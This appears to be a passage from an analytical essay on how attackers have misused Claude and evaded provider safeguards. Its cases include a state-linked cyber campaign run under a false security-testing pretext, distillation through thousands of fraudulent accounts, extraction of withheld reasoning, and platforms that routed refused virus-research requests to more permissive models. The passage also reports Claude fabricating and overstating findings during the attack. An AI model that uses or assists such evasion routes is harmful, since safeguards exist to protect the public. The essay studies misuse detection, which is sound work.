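The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. They probably wouldn't have needed that story if every task had looked harmless without it. Anthropic calls the role-play "key", so decomposition alone can't explain the campaign's success.

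Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. It bases this on the speed, number and pattern of requests, but doesn't say what unit of work it counted. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. If the two minutes went with the one hour and the ten minutes with the four hours, the person contributed only 3% or 4% of the total time, so the 80% to 90% estimate probably measures something other than time. Anthropic sees only what happens on Claude, so its records leave out any work the group did without it.

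Claude's errors limited the campaign. It frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything, but in a cyberattack they could often do this quickly, for example by trying a password. Someone assembling instructions for a chemical process has no test that quick, so similar errors would be a bigger obstacle to misuse there.

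The group's sustained activity eventually led to its detection. At the peak of this activity, the group sent several requests per second, far faster than a person could. Anthropic spent ten days investigating and banned accounts as it found them. It also notified affected organisations and the authorities, improved its cyber classifiers and began work on a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

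Security professionals criticised the report for its lack of evidence. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who complained that the report gave defenders no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as internet addresses, that let an organisation check whether the same attacker has been in its network. Without more evidence, readers have to take Anthropic's account largely on trust, though the criticism doesn't show that the account is wrong.

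Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is easier to check because it lists such traces for several other cases. Its account of one of these, a Russian espionage operation, also overlaps with a report Microsoft published in July 2026. Anthropic says the method it first saw in GTG-1002 has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including individuals. In one Chinese-speaking group, a lead agent divided the work among the other agents.

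### Collection over thousands of accounts

Distillation campaigns provide the clearest evidence that an organisation can collect answers through many accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

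By September 2026, Anthropic had disrupted further campaigns by seven Chinese labs. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, peaking at nearly three million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second.

These companies wanted to train their own models, not to complete one harmful answer. A training set can still be useful with thousands of exchanges missing, whereas a set of instructions may fail if one step is missing. The campaigns therefore show that fraudulent accounts are available in bulk, as Sun and colleagues' theorem assumes, but not that pieces collected this way can be assembled into a complete answer.

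The number of accounts an attacker has still matters when a provider halts harmful responses. Suppose the provider misses 0.01% of them and closes each account at its fifth halt. An attacker with 24,000 accounts could expect about twelve complete harmful responses. At five dollars each, the accounts would cost $120,000, which a large company or a state could probably afford.

One lab also sent over twelve thousand test requests, each using a different method to extract Claude's reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the lab then used the successful methods in a larger campaign.

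Moonshot and DeepSeek went further and got Claude to reproduce, in later sessions, reasoning that Anthropic had withheld. That reasoning already existed in full, unlike the missing part of a halted answer, which was never written.

Anthropic has an interest in how people read these findings, since it competes with the companies it accuses and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's restrictions to collect answers. That supports Anthropic's general account, although OpenAI competes with DeepSeek too.

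### Sending refused work to another model

In the reported case closest to a finishing model, a Claude classifier in May 2026 blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever, in ways that could make it more dangerous. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

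The platform's developers had built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator regained access within days and modified the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models. Before release, a test checked that the platform no longer sent Claude requests that Claude normally rejects.

As far as Anthropic reports, the second model received the whole request and none of Claude's text, so it replaced Claude rather than finishing Claude's answer. Anything it produced shows only what it could do alone. Claude did help with other parts of the research, and later edited written results that described the changes to the virus as a loss of function. The project got permitted help from Claude, while the platform sent a different model the requests that Claude would refuse.

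In another case, a researcher planned experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two weaker ones, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that the weaker models gave mostly clerical help. If so, the classifiers greatly reduced the help the research received, though they didn't stop it.

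Zhipu, one of the labs accused of distillation, similarly gave up trying to extract Fable 5's cyber abilities after the safeguards degraded its results, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another US company's model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees chose these models because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic couldn't determine whether the research in the biology cases was legitimate, so these aren't proven attacks. But they do show that some users respond to a block by switching to a model that will accept the whole request. This is simpler than completing a fragment, and it works even if the block left no text.

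### What exposed the cases

The reports don't always separate the signal that first exposed a case from the evidence that later identified who was behind it. The table gives the most specific explanation reported for each case. The last row, from Anthropic's September 2026 report, concerns a Russian propaganda operation that used Claude to produce material for a radio station in the Central African Republic.

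| Case | Reported evidence | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya platform | One blocked request, followed by an investigation | Single request |
| GTG-1002 | Sustained activity | Pattern over time |
| DeepSeek's collection | Shared payment methods and coordinated timing | Links between accounts |
| ScopeCreep | Large-scale abuse detection, signal not named | Unknown |
| Radio operation | A tip from outside investigators | Outside intelligence |

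Blocking a request can help a provider discover misuse as well as withhold harmful text. In the chikungunya case, one blocked request, together with the name of a military research institute, led Anthropic to a whole network. This works only if somebody investigates, and the platform had made that harder by using a service that doesn't retain customers' data.

Most of the harmful purposes were easier to see across many requests than in a single one. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in how they orchestrate the work rather than in technical skill.

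Real users can also be more careless than the ideal attackers assumed in the theory. One Russian buyer used Claude to obtain restricted goods through other countries, and Anthropic says that the individual requests, such as supplier searches and price enquiries, seemed mundane. But the buyer also had Claude write briefings that openly described the work as a way around European trade controls.

These examples can't show how often detection works, because a provider can report only the cases it has found. They are also skewed towards large operations. GTG-1002 sent several requests per second, and the distillers sent millions in total. Someone who asks six ordinary questions from six accounts over a month may leave no pattern that a provider would notice.

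### No reported case of a completed truncated answer

None of the OpenAI cases above describes anyone completing a truncated answer by resampling, continuing from a prefix or using a second model. The cases on cyberattacks, biology, fraud and distillation in Anthropic's September 2026 report do not describe this either.

This absence is very weak evidence that nobody has used a second model to complete a truncated answer. If a user finishes the answer with an open-weight model, the provider's records end with the halted response, just as they would if the user had given up. If 20 people had done this and each had a 2% chance of appearing in a report, perhaps because the police later seized a computer, there would still be a 67% chance that no report mentioned any of them.

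Resampling and prefix continuation happen on the provider's own service, so their absence from the reports is somewhat stronger evidence that they are not being used. But a provider may not recognise that a repeated request is meant to complete a halted answer, since honest users also try again after a false alarm. Anthropic says that it selects the most notable and novel cases rather than typical misuse, and repeated retries would probably not qualify. A provider might also leave out a method that worked to avoid teaching it to others.
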